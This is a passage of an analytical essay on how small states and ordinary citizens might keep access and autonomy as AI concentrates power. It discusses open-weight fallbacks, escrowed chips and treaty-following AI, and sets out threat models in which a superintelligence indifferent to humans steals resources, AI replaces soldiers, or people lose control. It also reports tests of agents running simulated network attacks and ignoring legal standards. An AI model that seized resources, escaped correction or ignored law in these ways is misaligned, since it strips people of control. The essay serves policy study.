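| Pooling among countries | Facing a supplier alone | Slow decisions and shared control | No pooled frontier model existed |
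| Open-weight models | A sudden cut-off | Weaker models, and computers to run them | Kept working |
| Domestic data centres | Foreign control of data and computing power | Capital, electricity and imported chips | Could run other models, but not the banned ones |

The United Arab Emirates is the usual example of a country that has successfully aligned itself with a superpower to get access to AI. It offered money and energy, and got advanced American chips and a huge data-centre project in return. It also had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access.

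Long friendship with the United States doesn't guarantee a country preferential access to advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that gave 18 close allies such access and capped sales to most other countries. The 18 did not include Singapore, Luxembourg or Iceland, although the last two are founding members of NATO. The Trump administration scrapped the rules that May, before their main parts took effect.

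A country that specialises in something an AI power needs gives that power a reason to keep trading with it, but the country can lose its speciality. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss for Britain. It recommends that governments screen foreign purchases of such companies and trade access to their countries' specialities for long-term access to AI models. Small countries can specialise in only a few things, so a wrong choice would hurt them more than it would a large country.

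After the June cut-off, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Leicht estimates that an allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years. The countries could afford this, but he thinks they probably won't pay. Five American companies are expected to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

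Brookings therefore suggests a smaller effort, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for factories, power grids and hospitals. Its main tool would be joint purchasing. EU public authorities already spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and binding orders would give new suppliers income they could borrow against. Airbus grew from European cooperation of this kind. Gaia-X, a European cloud project with little capital and no single party responsible for a product, never produced a serious competitor to the American companies.

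Gideon Rachman, a columnist at the Financial Times, doubts that middle powers can cooperate well enough to matter. Some evidence supports him. Brookings reports that European governments are competing over where the computers should go and whose company should lead, and that mistrust between Japan and South Korea remains unresolved. Washington may also object to such cooperation. According to a draft State Department letter reported by Reuters in August 2026, members of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter was obviously aimed at a new Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a club of middle powers.

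Joint purchasing seems achievable because it redirects money that governments already spend. Building a shared frontier model would require governments to agree on far more, and their dependence on American protection would make it hard to resist pressure to stop.

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, but the best open model is weaker than the best closed ones. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried the Chinese open model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network where a full break-in took 32 steps. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The developer also recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a country needs computing hardware as well as the download.

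The supply of new open models isn't secure either. China could stop its companies from releasing them, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese models. They advise governments to store copies of the models they may need and to practise switching to them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 100 a year from a frontier model and would gain 80 from the best open model, which it keeps as a fallback. In a nineteen-day interruption, it would lose about 5 with no model and about 1 with the fallback. If the fallback costs 5 a year to maintain, that is slightly more than it saves in one such interruption a year. But it also reduces the loss from a permanent cut-off from 100 a year to 20, which makes the supplier's threat to end access much weaker. This is probably the better reason to have a fallback. The protection shrinks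 if frontier models improve faster than open ones.

**Domestic data centres.** Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running capable models for a country's government and essential services would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. At $100 million, the cost per person would be about $16 in Singapore, $150 in Luxembourg and $260 in Iceland, which all three could easily afford. The same sum would be roughly 0.7% of Rwanda's annual national income.

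Having a data centre within its borders gives a country less independence than it might seem, because the chips are usually American and the June order covered transfers of the models within foreign countries as well as exports to them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies now sell "sovereign" AI products to governments and may define sovereignty to suit themselves. The paper compares this with the twentieth-century Middle East, where foreign companies controlled much of the oil.

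Leicht suggests that countries host data centres for American companies in exchange for guaranteed access to the models they run. Washington could still break the agreement, but it would risk losing computing power that its own companies had paid for. This gives the weaker country leverage that a data centre for its own use would not.

It makes sense for a rich small state to keep buying frontier access while also keeping a copy of an open model and enough computers to run it. This backup would make a cut-off tolerable, but the country would still fall behind during a long one.

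### What the three small states are doing

Singapore has treated AI much as it treats defence, by building some capacity of its own and dealing with several powers. Its government backs SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. Yew and colleagues report that SEA-LION has been praised for outperforming leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. SEA-LION's developers have built versions on open models from Meta, Google and China's Alibaba, so they don't depend on one foreign source. Singapore has also agreed to work with Anthropic on testing models for safety and security.

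Chatham House names Singapore as one of the few countries suited to hedging between AI powers, because it has the technical skill to combine different suppliers' systems. Hedging adds complexity, and each power may suspect Singapore of favouring another.

Luxembourg works mainly through the EU. In December 2024 the EU's supercomputing partnership chose it as one of the first seven sites for an "AI factory", a centre that gives companies and researchers computing power and expert help. Luxembourg also has a partnership with the French AI company Mistral. In 2017 it agreed to host a "data embassy" for Estonia, a data centre where Estonia keeps copies of essential government data under protections like those of an embassy. Estonia's government could keep working from those copies if it lost control of its territory or its computers at home.

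Iceland has relied more on American companies. It worked with OpenAI from 2023 to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, a language with fewer than 400,000 speakers that companies had little commercial reason to support. In November 2025 it announced a trial with Anthropic that gave hundreds of teachers access to Claude. The June order did not cover those older models, but a broader one could have affected Icelandic classrooms. Iceland also has a share in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that several European countries own together.

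None of the three states is trying to build a frontier model, which seems right because even the largest middle powers struggle to afford one. Their choices resemble their older security policies, with Luxembourg relying on an organisation and Iceland leaning towards the United States.

### Small states and the rules for AI

Small states also try to influence the rules on AI. In September 2024 Singapore and Rwanda presented the *AI Playbook for Small States* at a United Nations summit. They had developed it through the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries that originally limited membership to countries of up to 10 million people. According to Yew and colleagues, the guide encourages small states to form coalitions that combine their demand and talent. A company may ignore Iceland's wishes about language or safety but listen to fifty countries buying together.

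On 15 October 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a compact between governments, technology companies and the wider international community (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). Small and developing countries would help write the rules, and everyone would start from a frank shared assessment of the risks. Balakrishnan argued that even the superpowers would never control every part of the technology and would always depend on others to some degree.

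He compared today's technology companies with the British and Dutch East India companies, which raised armies, signed treaties and governed territory. The British company helped found modern Singapore as a free port. He said he hoped the new companies would be different, but their decisions about access and safeguards already affect other countries' security. The June case complicates the comparison, because a government overruled the company within three days of a product launch.

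Singapore had some success chairing a United Nations working group on digital security from 2021 to 2025, whose members reached agreement despite their rivalries. Rules for AI are still weak, however. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the general-purpose AI provisions enacted in jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only 22% are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

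The law of the sea, which Singapore helped negotiate, is an encouraging precedent, but the great powers had their own reasons to want free passage for ships. It is less clear why the United States would accept a general duty to share its best models.

Narrower promises may be easier to get. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails. The United States could still withdraw a dangerous model under such an agreement, but it would have to tell its allies why and could let their cyber agencies keep using the model.

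## Whether a country dominant in AI would stay restrained

Published criteria, allied exemptions and backup models help a country whose supplier still has some reason to listen to it, but a supplier far enough ahead might have none. The earlier test, in which a strong state holds back as long as V − C − S − R < T, gives a rough idea of what would still restrain such a supplier.

| | Earlier example | Dominant in AI | Dominant, with abundance |
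|---|---|---|---|
| V, what it could extract | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| C, cost of fighting and holding the territory | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| S, punishment by other states | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| R, trust lost among its partners | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| T, value of dealing with an independent neighbour | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| V − C − S − R | −5 | 33 | −2 |
| Does restraint pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

The numbers are still invented. In the second column, automated weapons make conquest easy, no rival is strong enough to punish it, and AI does most of the work that the weak state used to sell. In the third column, the dominant country is so rich that another country's wealth is hardly worth taking.

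The same test can be written as V < C + S + R + T. The right side was 65 in the earlier example and is 9 in the other two, so a dominant country would hold back only if it had very little to gain. With abundance, the gain is 5, which is only slightly below 9. If S and R also fell to zero, the right side would be 4, and conquest would be worthwhile even though the country hardly needed what it would gain.

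### The assumptions that decide the result

The most doubtful assumption is that the dominant country would have no strong rivals. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that being first to superintelligence matters less than the size of the gap, so China would probably keep its position if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) say it is far from clear that any country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because that country would have to become almost safe from nuclear retaliation.

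Rivals might also prevent such a lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to use cyberattacks or strikes on data centres to sabotage any project that threatens to give one state a monopoly on power. Small states would then keep some of the benefit they now get from great-power rivalry. But the paper also describes a lesser superiority that lets a country subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Even that could leave a small state helpless if it had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

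Abundance lowers V only if the dominant country's wants can be satisfied. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues against assuming this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. A superintelligence that captured the rest of the sun's light would lose almost nothing by sparing the tiny share that reaches the earth. Yudkowsky compares that share to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which Arnault doesn't give to a stranger either. Yudkowsky is writing about AI systems that don't care about people. A government answerable to human beings might be easier to satisfy, but some governments have kept wanting territory long after they became rich.

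V can also include security, which wealth doesn't guarantee. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that a country with a decisive advantage could use it to shut down every other AI programme by force. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* considers it implausible that several groups would hold such an advantage one after another without any of them using it to entrench itself. A leading country that expects to be overtaken has a strong motive to use its advantage, even against countries with nothing worth taking.

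The motive would be weaker against a country that posed no threat. *The three main doctrines* describes one version of American dominance in which the United States promises not to interfere in other countries and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and those countries accept limits on developing it themselves in return. This is close to Lake's exchange of order for obedience. Luxembourg and Iceland would give up little, since neither is trying to build frontier AI, but they would depend on the United States to keep its promises.

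### The Vassal's Wager

Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, ask what countries would do if no international agreement stopped the development of dangerous AI. They expect the superpowers to race for superintelligence and the middle powers to have very little influence on the result. A middle power might then resort to what they call the Vassal's Wager, which means allying with one superpower and hoping that it respects its ally's sovereignty after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Four things have to go right:

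1. The patron is the first to develop overwhelming AI.
2. It keeps control of that AI.
3. It avoids war with its rivals, who may attack when they see that they are about to lose for good.
4. It respects its ally's sovereignty afterwards, when the ally has no recourse.

Suppose the four steps have a 50%, 80%, 80% and 60% chance of going well, each assuming that the earlier ones did. The wager then has about a 19% chance of succeeding, although no single step is unlikely.

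Siding with a patron can be a reasonable bet for a small state even if it is unlikely to succeed. A neutral country would also suffer from a great-power war or an uncontrolled AI, and a small state's choice of side would hardly affect who won. The bet therefore depends on whether the winner would treat its allies better than neutral countries. Patrons have a reason to do so today. Chatham House calls the United Arab Emirates a valued partner and not a vassal, because its investments help to extend American dominance in AI. A winner that no longer needed investment would have less reason to treat allies better. A small state should therefore probably give more weight to how a potential patron treats countries it doesn't need than to that patron's chances of winning the AI race.

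### Davidson's two-stage plan

Tom Davidson's plan for middle powers, published by Forethought, is meant to improve the odds of the fourth step. It relies on the United States needing other democracies' help to stay ahead of China.

In the first stage, the middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves rapidly. Some of this overlaps with the access strategies already available, such as hosting data centres, but other parts are much more confrontational. The middle powers would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States if Washington refused them frontier models. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres to destroy the computers if the United States broke the deal. Davidson concedes that threatening to switch sides is well outside what governments now consider acceptable.

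Amadori and colleagues are more pessimistic about this leverage. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Nuclear threats would be unconvincing because it is hard to say which advance in AI would trigger them and there is no mild way to carry them out. The disagreement is partly about timing. Leverage that lasts five years is enough if superintelligence is three years away, but if it is fifteen years away, the middle powers may have nothing left to bargain with by then.

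In the second stage, they use their leverage to get superintelligent systems that refuse to help crush other states. Davidson argues, optimistically, that the United States would give up little by agreeing to this. It could still grow as rich as it liked, and in return other countries would cooperate and leave its data centres alone. Either stage alone might be enough, since countries that stayed strong wouldn't need this safeguard.

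Davidson raises three serious objections to his own second stage. The first is that a binding promise would be hard to verify. Besides inspecting how the AI was trained, other countries would have to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it later, which he compares to predicting who would win a civil war. The second is that the promise could not be reversed. The third is that it would require permanently handing power to AI, which Americans might consider insane.

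He thinks the handover would more realistically be gradual, with no clear point at which people lost the ability to take back control. That would leave a protected country unsure whether its protection was binding yet. Patell and Guest add that the ability to correct an AI's goals is widely considered necessary for avoiding accidents, and that a method for making good principles permanent would work for bad ones too.

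Small states also have little to bargain with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever won would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one country has won, it has no reason to share. Iceland can't make this trade because it has no chance of winning. It would benefit only if the larger countries agreed on a rule that covered every state, such as a general promise to respect sovereignty. A promise made only to named partners might not protect it.

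### Promises that could bind a dominant country

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties that worsen the ordinary commitment problem. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. And today's leaders, even if sincere, may be replaced or may change their minds once dominance is within reach.

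A large sacrifice made in advance doesn't help a government show good faith. An aggressive government would make the same sacrifice, because it gains even more than a restrained one from being trusted until it is ready to act. A penalty imposed only for breaking the promise could work, but it has to exceed the gain from breaking it. In the second column of the table, restraint is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 31.

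One of their more speculative ideas is escrow, where a third party holds something valuable as security. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Iceland, with its cheap electricity, would be a natural host. The United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to attack the host and the victim at the same time, before the host could react. The larger weakness is that the United States could build newer chips at home until it no longer needed the ones abroad.

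Other proposals put the restraint into the machines. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a military drone might distinguish attack from defence well enough that its makers could verifiably train it to refuse to attack. It also suggests a guarantee not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Such a guarantee would give some protection to Luxembourg and Iceland, which rely on their allies' nuclear weapons.

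Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that obey their government except when an instruction would breach a chosen treaty. If that treaty were the UN Charter, the agents would refuse to help their own government carry out an invasion. *Law-Following AI 3* explains that this matters for bargaining because a state acts only through its agents, so nobody will rely on its promises if those agents may break them.

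Current AI agents are nowhere near reliable enough to support a treaty guarantee. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes a test on realistic tasks governed by EU law. When the testers gave the agents the text of the law and examples of breaches to avoid, average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached 70%. The testers were asking the agents to obey the law, whereas a treaty guarantee would have to hold against a government that was trying to get around it.

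Patell and Guest are fairly hopeful about partial measures, because an adversary that is uncertain about American power and intentions needs only enough reassurance not to start a war. Their reason for hope doesn't apply to the weakest states. Washington has a reason to reassure China, which could attack its data centres, but it doesn't have the same reason to reassure Luxembourg, which poses no military threat.

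### Thompson's model of trade and theft

A dominant power might still find it profitable to leave weaker parties with something. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to acquire zinc, which people own, and it can either trade for the zinc or steal it. Thompson makes the people's position worse in stages, each with a rough equivalent for a small state.

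| What limits the theft | How it works in the model | A small state's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | People can punish theft, and doing so costs them less than putting up with it | Other states are able and willing to punish a conqueror |
| Exit | People can move production to a rival AI, so the local one takes only a little | The state can change patrons, or its capital and workers can leave |
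| Encompassing interest | With no rival left, the AI profits most from people who stay productive | The dominant country takes a regular share and leaves the state intact |
| Payment in advance | People produce only what they need until the AI pays them | The state refuses to build or supply anything before it receives something in return |

Being able to leave for a rival power protects a country only while it has at least two powers to choose between. It also protects wealth that can move to a rival's territory, such as Luxembourg's investment funds, better than wealth that can't, such as Iceland's rivers.

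The idea of an encompassing interest comes from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler with secure control of a territory benefits from everything it produces, so ruining it would reduce the ruler's own income. Suppose plundering a country yields 100 this year and 10 every year after that, because people who have lost everything stop producing much. A moderate tax yields 40 every year. In Thompson's model, the ruler prefers the tax if

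d ≥ (100 − 40) / (100 − 10) ≈ 0.67

where d is the value today of receiving 1 next year. A patient ruler with d at 0.95 values the tax at 800 in total and the plunder at 290. An impatient one with d at 0.5 values the tax at 80 and the plunder at 110, so it plunders.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan. But patience also depends on what the stolen goods could earn. If an AI-driven economy doubled every year, as Davidson thinks possible, 1 invested today would be worth 2 next year, which puts d at 0.5. Even a ruler that expected to live forever would then do better to take everything at once and invest it. Rapid growth makes a dominant country richer and so perhaps less greedy, but it also increases the investment returns the country gives up by waiting for tax revenue.

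An AI with only one chance to take anything can't steal zinc that people haven't produced yet, so it may have to pay them in advance to produce it. This works if the weak can safely refuse. The occupiers Liberman studied overcame a similar refusal by controlling the food supply.

Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome occurs only if sanctions don't work, nobody can leave, and the AI is impatient, all at once. But avoiding that outcome is a low standard, because Thompson accepts that the model still allows for slavery, with a patient owner providing food, healthcare and education as long as they increased output. A country in that position would have no influence and no freedom from domination, and any prosperity would depend on what its owner found profitable.

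### Whether the weak would still have anything to sell

The last two protections in Thompson's model require the weak to produce something the strong want. Thompson uses comparative advantage to defend the assumption that they would. Even if an AI were better than people at everything, its time might be worth more designing advanced machines than mining zinc, so it would gain by leaving the mining to people.

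Comparative advantage gives the strong a reason to trade with the weak rather than ignore them, but much less reason to let them keep their land. Suppose a country's people produce 10 a year with its land and energy, and AI and robots could produce 100 with the same resources. If the country's ownership is secure, its people can rent out the land and energy and live very well without working. Otherwise, a conqueror could gain the same 100 by seizing those resources, and would have a reason to remove the people living there.

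*AGI and war* applies this to the United States and Mexico. Today an invasion would destroy much of what the United States gains from trade with Mexico, because that trade depends on Mexican workers. If AI made human labour nearly worthless, Mexicans would live on income from property, which is easier to steal than labour. That would lower T, as in the second column of the table, and could also raise V above the 40 assumed there. The attacker's own factories and data centres would also be more valuable, so it would lose more in a counter-attack. This would partly offset the greater incentive to invade, but only while somebody could still counter-attack.

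Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. But payment wouldn't work on an AI that wants nothing they have, so this solution fails when they most need it.

The safest things for a weak state to sell are those that conquest would destroy, because they raise T without raising V. Qatar's mediation is one example, since neither side would trust a mediator that belonged to the other. Holding chips in escrow would be another. Both services are worth little unless at least two powers still distrust each other, so a single dominant country might have little use for them. Cheap electricity and minerals would keep their value, but a conqueror would want them too.

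### Goodwill, domestic politics and habit

A dominant country might hold back even when conquest would benefit it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, yet it did not attack the Soviets. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that killing millions of people in something other than self-defence would have been politically unacceptable.

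This is encouraging, but the United States also had only around ten bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. A country dominant in AI might face no such danger, and it might not have to kill many people. Shutting down a power grid or manipulating an election could be enough to control a small state, and would trouble the conscience much less than destroying Moscow.

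A dominant country needs only slight goodwill to spare weaker ones if doing so takes little of its wealth. Governments are a little more generous than the billionaire in Yudkowsky's example, who gives nothing to a stranger. Rich countries gave about 0.3% of their national income in official aid in 2024, several times Luxembourg's share of world output. But goodwill can end quickly. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, and the countries that relied on it had no say.

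Domestic politics seems to restrain a dominant country less than one might hope. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters might care more about a promise to an ally such as Iceland. But public anger restrains a president only if people know what is happening, and the law permits much secrecy. The president can limit notice of a covert operation to eight leading members of Congress and, by repeatedly citing extraordinary circumstances, keep the full intelligence committees uninformed indefinitely.

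Congress has also lost much of its control over open uses of force. Presidents argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 fell short of the hostilities or war that would have required congressional approval. That argument would fit an AI-enabled attack even better. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an automated attack might involve no troops and end sooner. Stronger laws would help, but if they only allowed Congress to object afterwards, the objection might come too late. President Cleveland, for example, believed the overthrow of Hawaii's queen was wrong but could not restore her.

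A dominant country's political system might change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. A leader who no longer needed soldiers, officials or taxpayers would have fewer people to restrain him, both at home and abroad. Davidson therefore thinks that middle powers have an interest in keeping America democratic, though a small state such as Luxembourg could probably do little about it. Legal limits built into government AI might help. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* points out that systems that refuse to break the law would block a government's unlawful acts in advance, without waiting for a court.

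Habit may be the restraint most likely to survive at first. Officials who have spent their careers consulting allies and respecting borders would probably not stop as soon as their country gained a decisive advantage. But habits formed among rough equals may not last among people who have never had to bargain with anyone, and the United States threatened Greenland while it still had strong rivals and needed its allies. Habit could give weak countries some years to get promises written into law and into the AI systems, if the dominant country's leaders were still willing to make them.

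## People without capable AI inside their own country

A person is far weaker relative to their own government than Iceland is relative to the United States. But people can turn to courts and police, and small states mostly have no equivalent. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, 2026) notes that there is anarchy between states, while a government enforces contracts and protects property within a country. Citizens of a democracy also choose that government, whereas Icelanders have no vote in American elections.

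In other ways a person is worse off than a small state. When the United States refused to lend Iceland money in 2008, Iceland could turn to the Nordic countries, but a person usually faces one government. Moving abroad requires another country's permission, and only about 4% of people live outside the country where they were born. A person also has no army and no territory to offer for a military base. The government that protects people from each other is also best able to harm them.

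Citizens have the advantage of numbers. The United States has roughly two million soldiers and police officers for about 340 million people, so its government relies on most people to comply willingly. AI could make a government much less dependent on its citizens.

### Why governments need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep a state working in their interests. They influence it deliberately, above all by voting, and they influence it without trying, because it can't run without their labour, taxes, military service and cooperation. The paper suggests that this second influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because every state so far has depended on its people. In its account, the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights.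 It cites South Korea and Taiwan, autocracies that invested in education and became democracies about two generations later.

AI could replace each of these contributions. If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become too complex for anyone to use without it.

Replacing police and soldiers with machines could matter most. At present a government can't badly mistreat the part of the population its soldiers come from, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had thousands of armed men ready. The local commanders let the march pass, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. Machines would have no friends or relatives in the crowd, and AI surveillance might find the organisers before anyone marched.

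*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about companies as well as states. It argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisation's hold on power through votes or revolt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government spends 10 a year on each citizen's education and health and gets 15 back in taxes. Even a selfish ruler would spend the money. If AI took over the work and the return fell to 1, the same spending would lose 9, and only votes, fear of revolt or goodwill could justify it.

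Weapons have changed how widely power is shared before. Drago and Laine recount that bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Drones that need no soldiers could favour small elites again.

### The evidence from oil states

Both accounts rely on rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and need little from their people. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per head a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

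The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a serious rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and defeat it with drones. A ruler who had bought people's loyalty could also return to repression once the danger had passed.

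Norway is a more encouraging example. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. A country like Luxembourg would therefore start from a good position. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norway still needs human workers, officials and soldiers. Democracy has not yet been tested in any country where the government needs almost nothing from its people.

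*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates its case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most Saudi and Omani citizens are fairly well off, but they can't remove their rulers. The Gulf states support a narrower claim, that a government can keep people comfortable without needing their work or giving them any control. This is still domination, because their comfort depends on what the ruler decides.

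Rich democracies also spend heavily on people who no longer work. Public pensions take about 8% of GDP in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. So people need not be productive for a government to look after them. But pensioners vote, and the workers who fund their pensions expect to grow old too. If hardly anyone worked, government support would depend more on recipients' votes.

Taxing AI and giving the money to everyone would solve the income problem, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. *Token Taxes* therefore proposes that governments pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. An early law would help only if later governments kept it. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind countries that did not.

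### Whether everyone would lose power

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity as a whole could permanently lose its influence. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that this is unlikely unless AI pursues goals its owners don't want. He argues that if AI does what its owners want, they receive the income from it, and officials still give the orders. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control through competition, and so few people could probably agree on how to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

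This seems right about the few dozen, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else. Davidson accepts that a government has less reason to serve citizens whose work it doesn't need. He adds that nobody would have to plan to seize power, because owners and officials could let markets and competition take their course while other people's influence shrank.

He is fairly relaxed about the timing, because a gradual process leaves time to understand it and respond. That is convincing if everyone is losing power, because then everyone wants to stop the process. But if power is passing to a small group, the people best able to stop the process benefit from it.

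Concentrated power need not be permanent, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why attempts to correct it would fail. The most plausible explanation is that strikes, protests and mutinies, which work by withholding something the rulers need, would be much less effective against rulers who could replace the strikers and soldiers with machines.

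### Why the strong might respect weak owners

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that people could keep what they own even if nobody needed their work. He wants AI systems to have property rights too, so that they would have something to lose if they rebelled. His main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take all of it and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing.

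Alaska has about 740,000 people, slightly more than Luxembourg. If the other 340 million or so Americans took Alaska's wealth and divided it equally, each would get about $2,900, a poor return for making every house and pension in the country less secure.

Assadi cites Soviet Russia after 1918, when the government seized industry and requisitioned crops, as evidence of the damage expropriation does. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation can't explain the whole collapse.

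The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, questioned the comparison with Alaska. He said that Alaskans would fight, and that they are so similar to other Americans that anyone can imagine being in their place. He thought people who produced nothing would be easier to single out. The strong could take their property and reassure everyone who still did useful work that their own property was safe. Assadi answered that each generation of AI would eventually become obsolete, so a rule that the useless lose their property would threaten every generation.

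His answer applies even more strongly to people who own AI. They will grow old, their companies may fall behind, and much of their wealth consists of shares, which are worthless unless others respect the law. But the argument supports protecting only owners, and the poorer half of American households hold about 2.5% of household wealth.

Governments can take away public payments much more easily than property. Alaska, for example, has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half because the state was short of money, while Alaskans' houses remained as secure as before. The state's supreme court later allowed the cut.

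Strong groups have also taken property from weak owners without making their own property less secure. Assadi's example is the Cherokees, who had taken up modern farming, as the American government encouraged them to. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws did not apply on Cherokee land, but within a few years the United States drove them out. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars against them grew worse. But white settlers' property stayed secure and the American economy kept growing. Settlers had no reason to fear losing their own land, because the line between people whose property was respected and everyone else was so clear.

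Assadi notes some exceptions. A single AI with no equals would have nobody to alarm, and AI systems that cooperated well enough might not need property rules. He regards Tasmania, where nineteenth-century British colonists destroyed the native society, as the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited the takers. The Tasmanians had no authorities who could negotiate. He infers that the danger is greatest when a separate and much stronger society arrives suddenly. People who share courts, companies and families with the owners of AI should be safer.

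### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein base their case for AI rights on trade. They begin by modeling humans and AI systems as players in a game with invented payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

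Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no working court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

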